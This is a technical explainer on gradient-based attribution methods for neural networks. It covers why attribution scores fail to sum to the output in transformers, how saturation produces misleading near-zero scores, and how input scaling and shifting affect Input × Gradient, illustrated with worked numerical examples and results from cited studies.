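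Hesse and colleagues then lowered the contrast of the images by multiplying them by smaller and smaller factors. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free network's stayed the same. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies every logit and every attribution score of a homogeneous network by 0.3, so the predicted class and the heatmap's pattern don't change. In the ordinary network, the biases keep their size as the image fades, and the example heatmaps for the original and faded images differed visibly.

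Removing biases isn't always an option, because it requires training a new network, and the resulting homogeneous network must output zero for a zero input, which may not suit the task. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing the effect on accuracy first. Agreement with Integrated Gradients also doesn't make zero a sensible baseline.

### Why the sum collapses in a transformer

*LibraGrad* (2024) proves that classical convolutional networks are complete when the biases are counted, and that several operations in transformers break this property. Biases aren't the only problem, because the scores also fail to sum to the output in the Llama language models, whose linear layers have no biases.

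One cause is normalisation. Transformers repeatedly rescale the list of numbers that represents each token, which keeps the activations in a manageable range. The original transformer used LayerNorm, which subtracts the list's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Doubling every x_i doubles the numerator and, apart from ε, the denominator, so y hardly changes. LayerNorm is therefore almost exactly a function of degree 0, and the scores of its inputs must sum to almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact relation. Writing R for a number's Input × Gradient score, and leaving aside LayerNorm's learned scale and shift,

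Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + ε)) · Σ_i R(y_i).

If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the backward pass through a single LayerNorm shrinks the sum of the scores to about 1/100,000 of its previous value.

Individual scores can be far from zero even when they sum to zero. For example, let a token's embedding be e = (3, 4), and let the model divide it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, does this up to a constant factor. Let the output be 5 times the first normalised number, so f = 5·(3/5) = 3. The gradient is (0.64, −0.48). Its second entry is negative because raising e_2 lengthens the vector and so shrinks the first normalised number. The scores are 3·0.64 = 1.92 and 4·(−0.48) = −1.92, which sum to 0.

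The same cancellation happens for each token separately if its embedding enters the model only through a normalisation. Scaling that one embedding then leaves the output unchanged, so its summed score is close to zero however much the token matters. BERT comes close to this case because it adds each token's word, position and segment embeddings and normalises the result before the first layer. Scores computed on the combined embedding therefore nearly cancel within every token, but scores computed on the word embedding alone need not, because scaling it while the other two stay fixed changes the direction of the combined embedding.

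Integrated Gradients is still complete here in theory, but a zero baseline makes the integral hard to compute. In the example, with ε = 0.00001 under the square root, the output rises from 0 to 99.8% of its final value in the first hundredth of the path. A sum over 100 equally spaced points misses nearly all of that rise and gives a total of about 0.014 instead of 3. Comparing the total with f(x) − f(0) reveals the error.

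Most transformers also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The embedding can then reach later layers without passing through the first normalisation, so its summed score no longer has to be zero. The sum still isn't meaningful, because most language models normalise again just before computing the logits. Suppose the first block uses the normalised embedding to compute (1, −1) and adds this to e = (3, 4). The result is (4, 3), which also has length 5. The output is 5 times the first number after normalisation, or 5·0.8 = 4, and its gradient with respect to (4, 3) is (0.36, −0.48). Scaling e doesn't change what the block adds, so the embedding's summed score comes only from the residual connection. It is 3·0.36 + 4·(−0.48) = −0.84, even though this is the only token and the output is 4.

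### How attention breaks the sum

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's current list of numbers. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of each token that token can attend to, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The token receives the weighted average of the values. The input therefore affects the result through both the values and the weights.

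Suppose a token attends to two others with values 4 and 0, and the products of query and key are 1.1 and 0. Softmax turns these products into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75·4 = 3. Scaling the values scales the output in proportion, so the values' scores sum to 3. Scaling up the query makes the weights more unequal, which also raises the output, and the query gets a score of 0.82. The keys get 0.82 for the same reason. The scores therefore sum to about 4.65, although the output is 3.

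Ali and colleagues derive the excess in general. The scores entering an attention head sum to the scores leaving it plus

2 · Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j,

where y_j is the head's output for token j, and Cov_j is the covariance, under token j's attention weights, between the query-key products q and the vectors x being averaged. The factor of 2 is there because queries and keys each contribute once. The excess vanishes only if the covariance terms happen to cancel or the products are unrelated to the vectors. Both come from the same tokens, so we should expect them to be related.

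### Treating the weights and the divisor as constants

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat two quantities as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights and the number by which each LayerNorm divides. With those fixed, attention is a weighted sum and LayerNorm is a linear function, so both preserve the total. In PyTorch the change takes one call to `detach()` in each place, which keeps a number's value but stops the gradient from flowing through it:

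```
y = sum_i  detach(weight_i) * value_i
y = (x - mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + eps))
```

The altered code leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and running ordinary Input × Gradient on it gives the scores of a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. In the example with e = (3, 4), holding the divisor at 5 makes the output f = e_1. The gradient is (1, 0) and the scores are 3 and 0, which sum to the output, 3.

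Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores against the output for a movie-review classifier and a transformer that recognises handwritten digits. The sums from the altered method followed the output closely, with small deviations that the researchers attribute to biases. The sums from plain Input × Gradient on the digits tended to fall as the output rose.

The two changes also improved the token rankings. Starting from a text made of blank tokens, Ali and colleagues restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest and averaged the probability of the correct class as they did so. On movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the average was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for Input × Gradient and 0.908 with both changes. For emotions in tweets, the figures were 0.516, 0.652 and 0.750. The two changes together beat plain Input × Gradient on all nine datasets, which included molecules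 and images. Most of the gain came from fixing LayerNorm's divisor. On SST-2, that change alone gave 0.907, while fixing only the attention weights gave 0.855.

Other parts of a transformer need similar treatment. One example in Vasileiou and Eberle's *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) is GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its total z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but its slope times z is 1.08. Holding Φ(z) constant gives a score of 0.84, which matches the output. Vasileiou and Eberle applied such rules to models that rate how similar two texts are, and scored pairs of words instead of single words. On a task built so that the relevant pairs were known, their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for the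 equivalent of Input × Gradient.

Scores may also fail to add up to the output because a method ignores position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier propagation methods for transformers left out positional encodings, the part of the input that represents each token's position, which violates conservation (another name for completeness).

One normalisation layer is easy to overlook in a large model, and missing it is enough to remove most of the sum. The program for *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, therefore stops if any normalisation layer that depends on the input still runs in its original form. It also records how much of the total remains at each stage of the network. Anyone who writes their own version can similarly compare the sums before and after each block. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues,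 2025) suggests another test. If all the model's biases are set to zero, the scores should sum exactly to the output.

### Should attention weights receive a share?

Researchers broadly agree on treating the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant, but they disagree about doing the same with attention weights. If the weights are constants, queries and keys get no credit, so the scores show which tokens supplied the information but not why the model attended to them. For example, when a model reads "Anna waved and Ben slept. Who waved?" and answers "Anna", the question may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right name. That influence passes through the attention weights, so treating them as constants leaves it out of the scores.

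In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) therefore send part of the score through the weights. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the product's score. Plain Input × Gradient would give each the full score, so together they would get twice what they should. For softmax, they use Input × Gradient unchanged, which loses some of the total. They argue that this loss is justified because softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs and should count as a hidden bias.

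In the example with values 4 and 0, this rule splits the output of 3 equally between the values and the weights. Of the 1.5 assigned to the weights, only 0.41 passes back through softmax to the query and the keys, and the hidden bias absorbs the other 1.09. This loss is easier to accept because equal weights would already have produced an output of 2.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al., 2025) criticizes the half-and-half rule because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. For the product 2·3·4 = 24, computing 2·3 first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 3·4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. In a small attention network trained without softmax, where the matrices can be multiplied in either order with the same result, the AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated Gradients, which is implementation invariant, gave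 identical scores for both.

You and colleagues also compared the scores with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT. On SST, the parent dataset of SST-2, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients reached only −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB, so completeness does not guarantee that scores predict the effect of removing a token. Masking tokens cumulatively, in order of their scores, put AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST.

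Arras and colleagues used a task with a known answer. They explained the difference between a model's logits for the singular and plural forms of a verb in about 29,000 natural sentences. A good method should give the verb's subject a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Random scores | Input × Gradient | Constant attention weights | AttnLRP |
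|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8.0% | 29.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 27.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7% | 32.1% | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.1% | 36.5% | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1% | 37.7% | 74.7% | 88.5% |

Unmodified Input × Gradient did no better than chance on the small GPT-2 model and only somewhat better on the Llama models. Either modification improved it greatly. Which one worked better depended on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why, since the families are built from similar components. They also showed that AttnLRP, like the version with constant weights, can be computed by making small changes to the forward code and then running Input × Gradient. On the models they timed, this implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

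Work from 2026 hasn't settled the matter, although several methods, including *HiLRP*, hold the attention weights constant. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also does this and describes the result as an explanation of the network given its actual attention pattern. In its test on an image transformer, a measure of how well the heatmap located the object fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when the full gradient was let through the attention block. That comparison counts against the plain gradient, but AttnLRP's halved version is a different rule.

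The same choice arises when researchers score a language model's internal components instead of its input. *RelP* (2025) replaces the plain gradient with these propagation rules. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP and treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, but applies the half rule to the products of two activations in gated layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes both treatments of attention.

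On present evidence, holding the normalisation divisor constant is the safe first step for any transformer. Holding the attention weights constant as well suits studies of which tokens supplied the content of an answer, while AttnLRP is the better candidate if the tokens that influenced where the model attended matter too. The two methods can rank tokens quite differently, so anyone publishing scores for a transformer should say which quantities they held constant.

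## Telling saturation from irrelevance when scores are near zero

A feature that the network ignores gets an Input × Gradient score of zero, but so can a feature on which the output depends heavily. One reason is saturation, where small changes to the feature barely change the output, even though the feature helped bring the output to its current value. Treating every near-zero score as irrelevance can therefore mean overlooking the features that contributed most to the output.

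### Four causes of a near-zero score

The score is a feature's value times its gradient, so it is near zero when either factor is. The gradient can be near zero because the network ignores the feature, because the function is flat at this input, or because the feature raises the output along one path through the network and lowers it equally along another.

Small changes to the running example produce all four cases. The example's hidden neurons are h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and its output is f = 2·h_1 + h_2. The input is (3, 1) in every row except the second, where it is (3, 0).

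| Cause | Output explained | Feature | Gradient | Score | Fall in output after setting the feature to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network ignores the feature | 3·x_1 − 3 | x_2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The feature's value is zero | f | x_2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The function is flat here | σ(f) | x_1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Two paths cancel | x_1 − h_2 | x_1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, a sigmoid σ turns the output of 8 into a probability of 0.9997, where the sigmoid's slope is almost zero. Setting x_1 to zero switches off both hidden neurons and lowers the probability to 0.5, but the score predicts a fall of only 0.003. In the last row, the output equals the smaller of the two inputs. Raising x_1 a little raises h_2 by the same amount, so the output stays at 1, but setting x_1 to zero lowers the output to 0.

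Printing the gradient beside the score identifies the second case, where the gradient is 1. In the other three cases, the score and gradient are both close to zero, and only further runs of the network can tell those cases apart.

### A confident output with tiny scores

The sigmoid's effect is easiest to see with a single input. For f(x) = σ(5x), the score is x · 5p(1 − p), where p is the output.

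| x | Output | Score | True rise from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

The score is close to the true rise in the output at x = 0.1, less than half of it at x = 0.5, and about a thousandth of it at x = 2. The score peaks at 0.224 near x = 0.31. Beyond that point, the score falls as x grows, even though the input's contribution keeps increasing.

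The score alone doesn't show where on this curve an input lies. Inputs of 0.00036 and 2 get the same score, which is correct for the smaller input because it raises the output only from 0.5 to 0.50045. The outputs do distinguish the two inputs. A high output with tiny scores is a warning, because something must have raised the output that far.

The saturation could come from a bias. A network that computes σ(10 + 0·x) outputs 0.99995 for every x, so its score of zero is correct. Running this network and σ(5x) at x = 0 tells them apart, because σ(5x) falls to 0.5 and the constant network's output doesn't change.

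A score of exactly zero is no better evidence of irrelevance than a tiny score. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) rounds to 1, so software that computes the sigmoid's derivative from its output p as p(1 − p) returns zero.

### Two inputs that can each produce the output

Saturation also occurs inside networks that have no final sigmoid. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has a single ReLU:

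f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2)

The output rises with x_1 + x_2 until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so both gradients and both scores are zero. Setting either input to zero lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

The zero scores correctly predict that removing one input won't change the output. But they can't be read as each input's share of the output's rise from 0 to 1, because they add up to 0. Integrated Gradients divides the full rise between the inputs by averaging each input's gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both gradients are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input gets 0.5.

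Saturation can give a feature a score of zero even when removing it would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the single-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an example. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This violates their sensitivity axiom, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

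The equal split at (1, 1) depends on the inputs having equal values. At (3, 1) each input alone is still enough to bring the output to 1, but Integrated Gradients gives them 0.75 and 0.25, because x_1 grows three times as fast along the line. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the increases. Whichever input comes first produces the whole rise, so each gets 0.5 at both points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right here, since Input × Gradient, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients give x_1 zero, 0.5 and 0.75 at (3, 1) because they measure different things.

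### Four checks

Someone who finds near-zero scores can run these checks, roughly in order of effort:

1. Explain the logit instead of the probability.
2. Plot f(αx) as α goes from 0 to 1.
3. Compare the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(0).
4. Compute Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

The table applies them to three of the examples.

| Check | σ(5x) at x = 2 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2) at (1, 1) | x_1 − h_2 at (3, 1) |
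|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.0005 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Scores for the logit | 10 | No sigmoid to remove | No sigmoid to remove |
| Plot of f(αx) | Rises early, then flat | Rises until α = 0.5, then flat | Straight line |
| Sum of scores; f(x) − f(0) | 0.0005; 0.500 | 0; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

Switching to the logit removes only the flatness that the final sigmoid or softmax adds. It also changes the quantity being explained, so the log-odds, which preserve the probability's ranking, are a safer choice with Input × Gradient. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* explains logits instead of probabilities because the softmax derivative vanishes for confident predictions, but it acknowledges that this misses parts of a model that suppress an answer.

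Plotting the output against α, the factor that scales the input, takes one forward pass per point. A curve that rises and then levels off before α = 1 indicates saturation, while a curve that is level throughout means scaling the input didn't change the output. The slope at α = 1 is the sum of the scores, so if the curve is level there, the scores sum to zero, though individual scores can still be large and cancel out. In a ReLU network without biases, the logit's curve is always a straight line, so this kind of saturation can't occur.

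Normalisation layers make the plot harder to interpret. If a model normalises its input embeddings, its output is nearly the same for all but very small α, even when no neuron has saturated.

The sum of the scores can also differ from f(x) − f(0) because of biases or normalisation, so a gap indicates saturation only when those effects are small. In a transformer, the gap usually tells us little. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports a normalised gap between the scores' sum and the target logit of 1.01 for Input × Gradient and 0.73 for its own method, where 0 would be a perfect match.

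Integrated Gradients needs more points when an input is saturated. For σ(5x) at x = 2, about three quarters of the rise in output happens in the first fifth of the path, and a sum over ten equally spaced points gives 0.375 instead of 0.5.

**DeepLIFT** needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, then works backwards as the chain rule does. Its Rescale rule replaces each neuron's derivative with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its total. In the redundant network, moving from the reference (0, 0) to the input lowers the ReLU's total from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, while the derivative at the input is 0. The weights into and out of the ReLU are both −1, so each input gets 1 · (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5, the same as with Integrated Gradients. However, two networks that compute the same function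 can get different DeepLIFT scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend explaining the logit, rather than the sigmoid output, when using DeepLIFT. For σ(x_1 + x_2) with a reference input of (0, 0), x_1 gets 0.5 at (50, 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100), because the output can rise by at most 0.5 and that rise is split between the two inputs.

### A zero that passes all four checks

The last column of the table shows a failure that the checks don't catch. The scores for x_1 − h_2 are 0 and 1, which sum to the output, and the plot is a straight line. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule give the same scores as Input × Gradient. Yet the output is the smaller of the two inputs, so it falls to 0 if either input does.

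Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive and negative contributions to a neuron's total and averages the effect of each with and without the other. In h_2, x_1 contributes +3 and x_2 contributes −1. Adding the +3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 without the −1 and by 2 with it, or 2.5 on average. Adding the −1 lowers the ReLU's output by 0 without the +3 and by 1 with it, or 0.5 on average. Since the network's output is x_1 − h_2, x_1 gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x_2 gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

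They found the same problem in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contained two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. Each pattern mattered only when the other was present. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule all sometimes failed to give the TAL1 pattern a positive score. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

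A simpler precaution is to set each suspicious feature to zero by itself. This reveals the dependence in x_1 − h_2, which scaling all the features together misses. Scaling them together is still worth doing to detect the redundant pair, since zeroing one feature at a time doesn't reveal it.

### Saturation in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested how common saturation was in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs, multiplied every pixel by α, and tracked the probability of the top class as α rose from 0 to 1. The curve flattened for all 30 images, including those whose final probability was well below 1. For most images, it flattened by about α = 0.2.

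The logits and the activations of the inner layers also flattened, so the final softmax wasn't the only cause. In the deepest layer examined, which had 50,176 neurons, the activations hardly changed after α = 0.6. The paper suggests that the gradients of important features are large early in training and vanish once the network has learned those features well. If so, a good model can be more prone to saturation than a poor one.

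In one photograph, for example, the network recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.994, but the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997. At low values of α, the largest gradients were on the camera. These maps used the gradient alone, but Input × Gradient uses the gradient at the same saturated point.

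The extent of saturation varied between networks. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only over the last tenth of the path. The output of an LSTM that predicts the next word also levelled off near α = 1. The LSTM gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, while the gradient at the input gave it a score of −0.0009.

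Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as Input × Gradient, so they concluded that saturation was uncommon in the network they tested. Saturation is therefore not a safe assumption for every network, and plotting f(αx) is a quick way to check for it.

### Networks built by hand

Nobody knows for certain which features a trained network used, so it is hard to say which attribution method is right. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. The string "accb" qualifies because an a comes before a b.

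Hao's first network for this task keeps counts, and each count grows in steps of tanh(u). Raising u pushes the tanh further into its flat part but doesn't change the network's decisions. For "accb", raising u lowered the Input × Gradient score for "a" and raised the score for "b", until all the scores were blank at u = 8. Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

The slope of tanh(u·x) at x = 1 is u·(1 − tanh²(u)), which is 0.44 at u = 0.7 and 0.0000036 at u = 8. Hao displays anything below 0.00001 as zero, so the second slope appears as zero. But the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is tanh(u), which approaches 1 as u grows.

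Hao then removed the highest-scoring letter from a string, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the string no longer qualified. Any string of these letters is a valid input, so the removals can't cause errors by making the input invalid. The table gives the average percentage of letters Hao had to remove, over 100 random strings. Lower is better. The automaton network is a second design for the same task.

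| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Setting one letter to zero | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Input × Gradient | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Gradient alone | 97.8% | 96.0% |

On the counting network, Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result, while Input × Gradient fell about midway between that and a random order. Some of its errors came from redundancy. In "aacb" it gave both a's a score of zero, because removing either one leaves a string that still qualifies.

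The automaton network reads one letter at a time and tracks which of several states it is in. Input × Gradient gave a nonzero score only to the last letter, and Integrated Gradients gave scores with no visible pattern. A third network, designed to match brackets, saturates so strongly that even Integrated Gradients returned only zeros. In theory, Integrated Gradients scores must sum to the change in output, so the numerical sum probably missed a very short part of the path from baseline to input where the gradient was large.

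These networks are small and extreme, and trained networks may rarely saturate so completely. But these examples show that a method can work well on one network and fail on another that gives the same outputs. Integrated Gradients is useful for checking near-zero scores, but its own scores also need checking.

### Noise from the flat part of the path

Integrated Gradients averages gradients over the whole path, including any part where the output no longer changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that this part often contributes more to the attribution than the rest, although one might expect it to contribute almost nothing.

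"Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients" explains the logits of three image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. It splits each path from baseline to input at the point where the logit has completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point came 28% of the way along the path on average (α = 0.28). The remaining 72% accounted for only a tenth of the rise, but the L2 norm of its scores was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. The ratios for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were about 1.8 and 1.7.

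Completeness allows this because it constrains only the sum of the scores. If the output is x_1 − x_2, it stays at 0 along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the scores are 1 and −1. Similarly, the gradients of individual pixels stayed far from zero on the flat part of the path, while their effects largely cancelled. Saturation in an image network can therefore produce a noisy heatmap instead of a blank one. Input × Gradient is especially prone to this because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path.

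Miglani and colleagues' remedy, Split IG, uses only the part of the path before the 90% point. To compare the versions, they blacked out pixels from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for Split IG, 0.249 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.157 for the flat part alone, and the order was the same on the other two networks. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also found better gradients where the output rises, and shows an image for which the gradient at α = 0.02 alone gave a good explanation.

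Explaining the probability instead of the logit can sometimes reduce the noise, because the softmax shrinks the gradients on the flat part of the path when the probability there is close to 1. Miglani and colleagues don't consider this a general solution, and they advise plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the combined scores.

### Language models

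Recent tests on language models also find flat regions, but Integrated Gradients is a less reliable remedy in these models. Several of the tests score the connections between a model's components instead of its input tokens, by multiplying the change in a component's activation by a gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how the gradient at a single point underestimates the importance of a connection where the loss is locally flat.

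Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured the effect of saturation in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. In one task, the model read that Amy and Laura had bought a snack and that Laura was giving it to someone, and had to supply the name "Amy". For one connection they plotted, the gradient was close to zero at the original input and on the first and last fifths of the path that Integrated Gradients uses. They then kept only the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores. This preserved 56.9% of the model's performance when the scores came from a single gradient, 62.4% with Integrated Gradients, and 80.1% with their own method, which bends the path away from flat regions. On a task about sequences of years, all three methods preserved over 96%, so the harm from saturation depends heavily on the task.

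In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found a counterpart of the redundant pair in the attention mechanism. Suppose a token attends to three others with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. Slightly lowering the first token's query-key product moves most of the lost weight to the second token, which supplies the same value. The gradient of the output with respect to that product is therefore only 0.49 · 0.02 = 0.0098, but would be about 0.25 if the second token's value were 0. Edin and colleagues found such redundancy in every input they examined.

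Their method, GIM, makes the attention weights more even during the backward pass, so that other tokens with different values affect the gradient. It also holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradients of products. On yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, Input × Gradient scored 0.18 and GIM 0.69, where a higher score means that removing the highest-ranked tokens hurt the prediction more. Without the attention change, which corrects for redundancy, GIM still scored 0.68, but without the constant divisor it scored 0.36. Redundant attention was common, but normalisation lowered the scores far more.

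The same experiments compared Integrated Gradients with Input × Gradient on seven models and six datasets, for a total of 42 comparisons. Integrated Gradients scored higher in 26, lower in 13 and the same in 3. It was better on every dataset with both Gemma models and worse on every dataset with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where it scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives a reason to expect Integrated Gradients to do poorly. At low values of α, the scaled embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training data, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average.

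*Matryoshka attribution* shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. It ranks a language model's attention heads and other components by how well the top-ranked ones preserve the model's behaviour. Input × Gradient nearly matched Integrated Gradients on four tasks about subject-verb agreement. It scored 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks, while Integrated Gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. Saturation would explain the difference, but so could the plain gradient's treatment of normalisation and attention, because AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19 on the same tasks by changing only the backward-pass rules, without integrating along a path. When a transformer's scores are near zero, it makes sense to recompute them with the normalisation divisor held constant before looking for saturation.

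## How rescaling or shifting the input changes the scores

A feature can also score near zero because of how the data is encoded. A pixel with the value 0 always scores zero, and the preprocessing determines whether that pixel is black, white or grey. Input × Gradient therefore has a reputation for being sensitive to input scaling, but "input scaling" covers several operations that affect the scores differently. Some express the same input in different numbers and adjust the network to match, while others change the input itself.

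The table applies them to the running example, in which h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and f = 2·h_1 + h_2.

| Operation | Input | Output | Gradient | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 8 | (3, 1) | 9 and 1 |
| Measure x_1 in units a tenth the size, adjust the weights | (30, 1) | 8 | (0.3, 1) | 9 and 1 |
| Subtract (3, 0), adjust the biases | (0, 1) | 8 | (3, 1) | 0 and 1 |
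| Standardise both features, adjust weights and biases | (1, 0) | 8 | (6, 0.5) | 6 and 0 |
| Multiply the input by 0.2, keep the network | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 and −0.2 |

The two kinds of operation affect the output differently. The output stays at 8 as long as the adjusted network still computes the same function of the same case, but it changes in the last row, where the network receives a different input.

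### A change of units

Suppose x_1 is a length of 3 cm and someone decides to record it as 30 mm. To keep the output the same, they must divide the weights on x_1 by 10:

h_1 = ReLU(0.1·x_1 + x_2 − 1)

h_2 = ReLU(0.1·x_1 − x_2)

Measuring the feature in millimetres instead of centimetres leaves the totals at 3 and 2. The feature's value rises from 3 to 30, but a millimetre has a tenth of the effect of a centimetre, so the gradient falls from 3 to 0.3. The score is 30·0.3 = 9, as before. In general, multiplying a feature by c divides its gradient by c, so the score doesn't change.

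The gradient alone depends on a feature's units. In centimetres, x_1 has a larger gradient than x_2 (3 against 1), but in millimetres it has a smaller one (0.3 against 1). Ranking the columns of a medical table by gradient would give a different order depending on whether the clinic recorded height in metres or centimetres. Input × Gradient avoids this problem, which is an advantage wherever features have different units.

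The cancellation is exact only if the weights are converted as above. A network retrained on the new units usually learns a somewhat different function, because input scale affects training. If its scores differ, the difference comes from the new model, not the formula.

### A shift of the zero point

Now subtract a constant m_i from each feature. To compensate, a first-layer neuron with weights w_i and bias b needs the new bias b + Σ_i w_i·m_i. All activations, the output and the gradient then stay the same, but the score of feature i becomes

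(x_i − m_i) · ∂f/∂x_i,

which differs from the old score by m_i times the gradient.

Subtracting (3, 0) from the input in the running example changes the biases from −1 and 0 to 2 and 3. The input is now (0, 1), the totals are 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 and 0 − 1 + 3 = 2, and the output is still 8. But the first feature's score drops from 9 to 0, so it now appears to contribute nothing, while the second feature's score stays at 1.

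This happens because zero in the new encoding is the point (3, 0) in the old one. The scores now estimate how the output at (3, 1) differs from the output at (3, 0), and x_1 is 3 at both points. The output at (3, 0) is 7, so the true difference is 1. The new scores sum to exactly 1 because no ReLU switches on or off between the two points, which keeps the gradient constant. The old scores summed to 10, when the true difference was 8.

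Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit combines a change of units with a shift. Suppose a model predicts that a shop sells 2 more ice creams for each additional degree Celsius. On a 20 °C day, the temperature's score is 20·2 = 40. The same temperature is 68 °F, where the gradient is 2/1.8 = 1.11 and the score is 75.6. In kelvins, the score is 293.15·2 = 586.3. The forecast is the same in all three cases, and the scores differ only because the scales have different zero points.

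### Standardising

Before training a network, people often standardise each feature by subtracting its mean μ_i and dividing by its standard deviation s_i. The score becomes

((x_i − μ_i) / s_i) · (s_i · ∂f/∂x_i) = (x_i − μ_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't affect the scores, like any change of units, but subtracting the mean still shifts the input. In the table, both features have a mean of 1, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The score of x_2 is zero because its value equals the mean, even though its gradient isn't zero.

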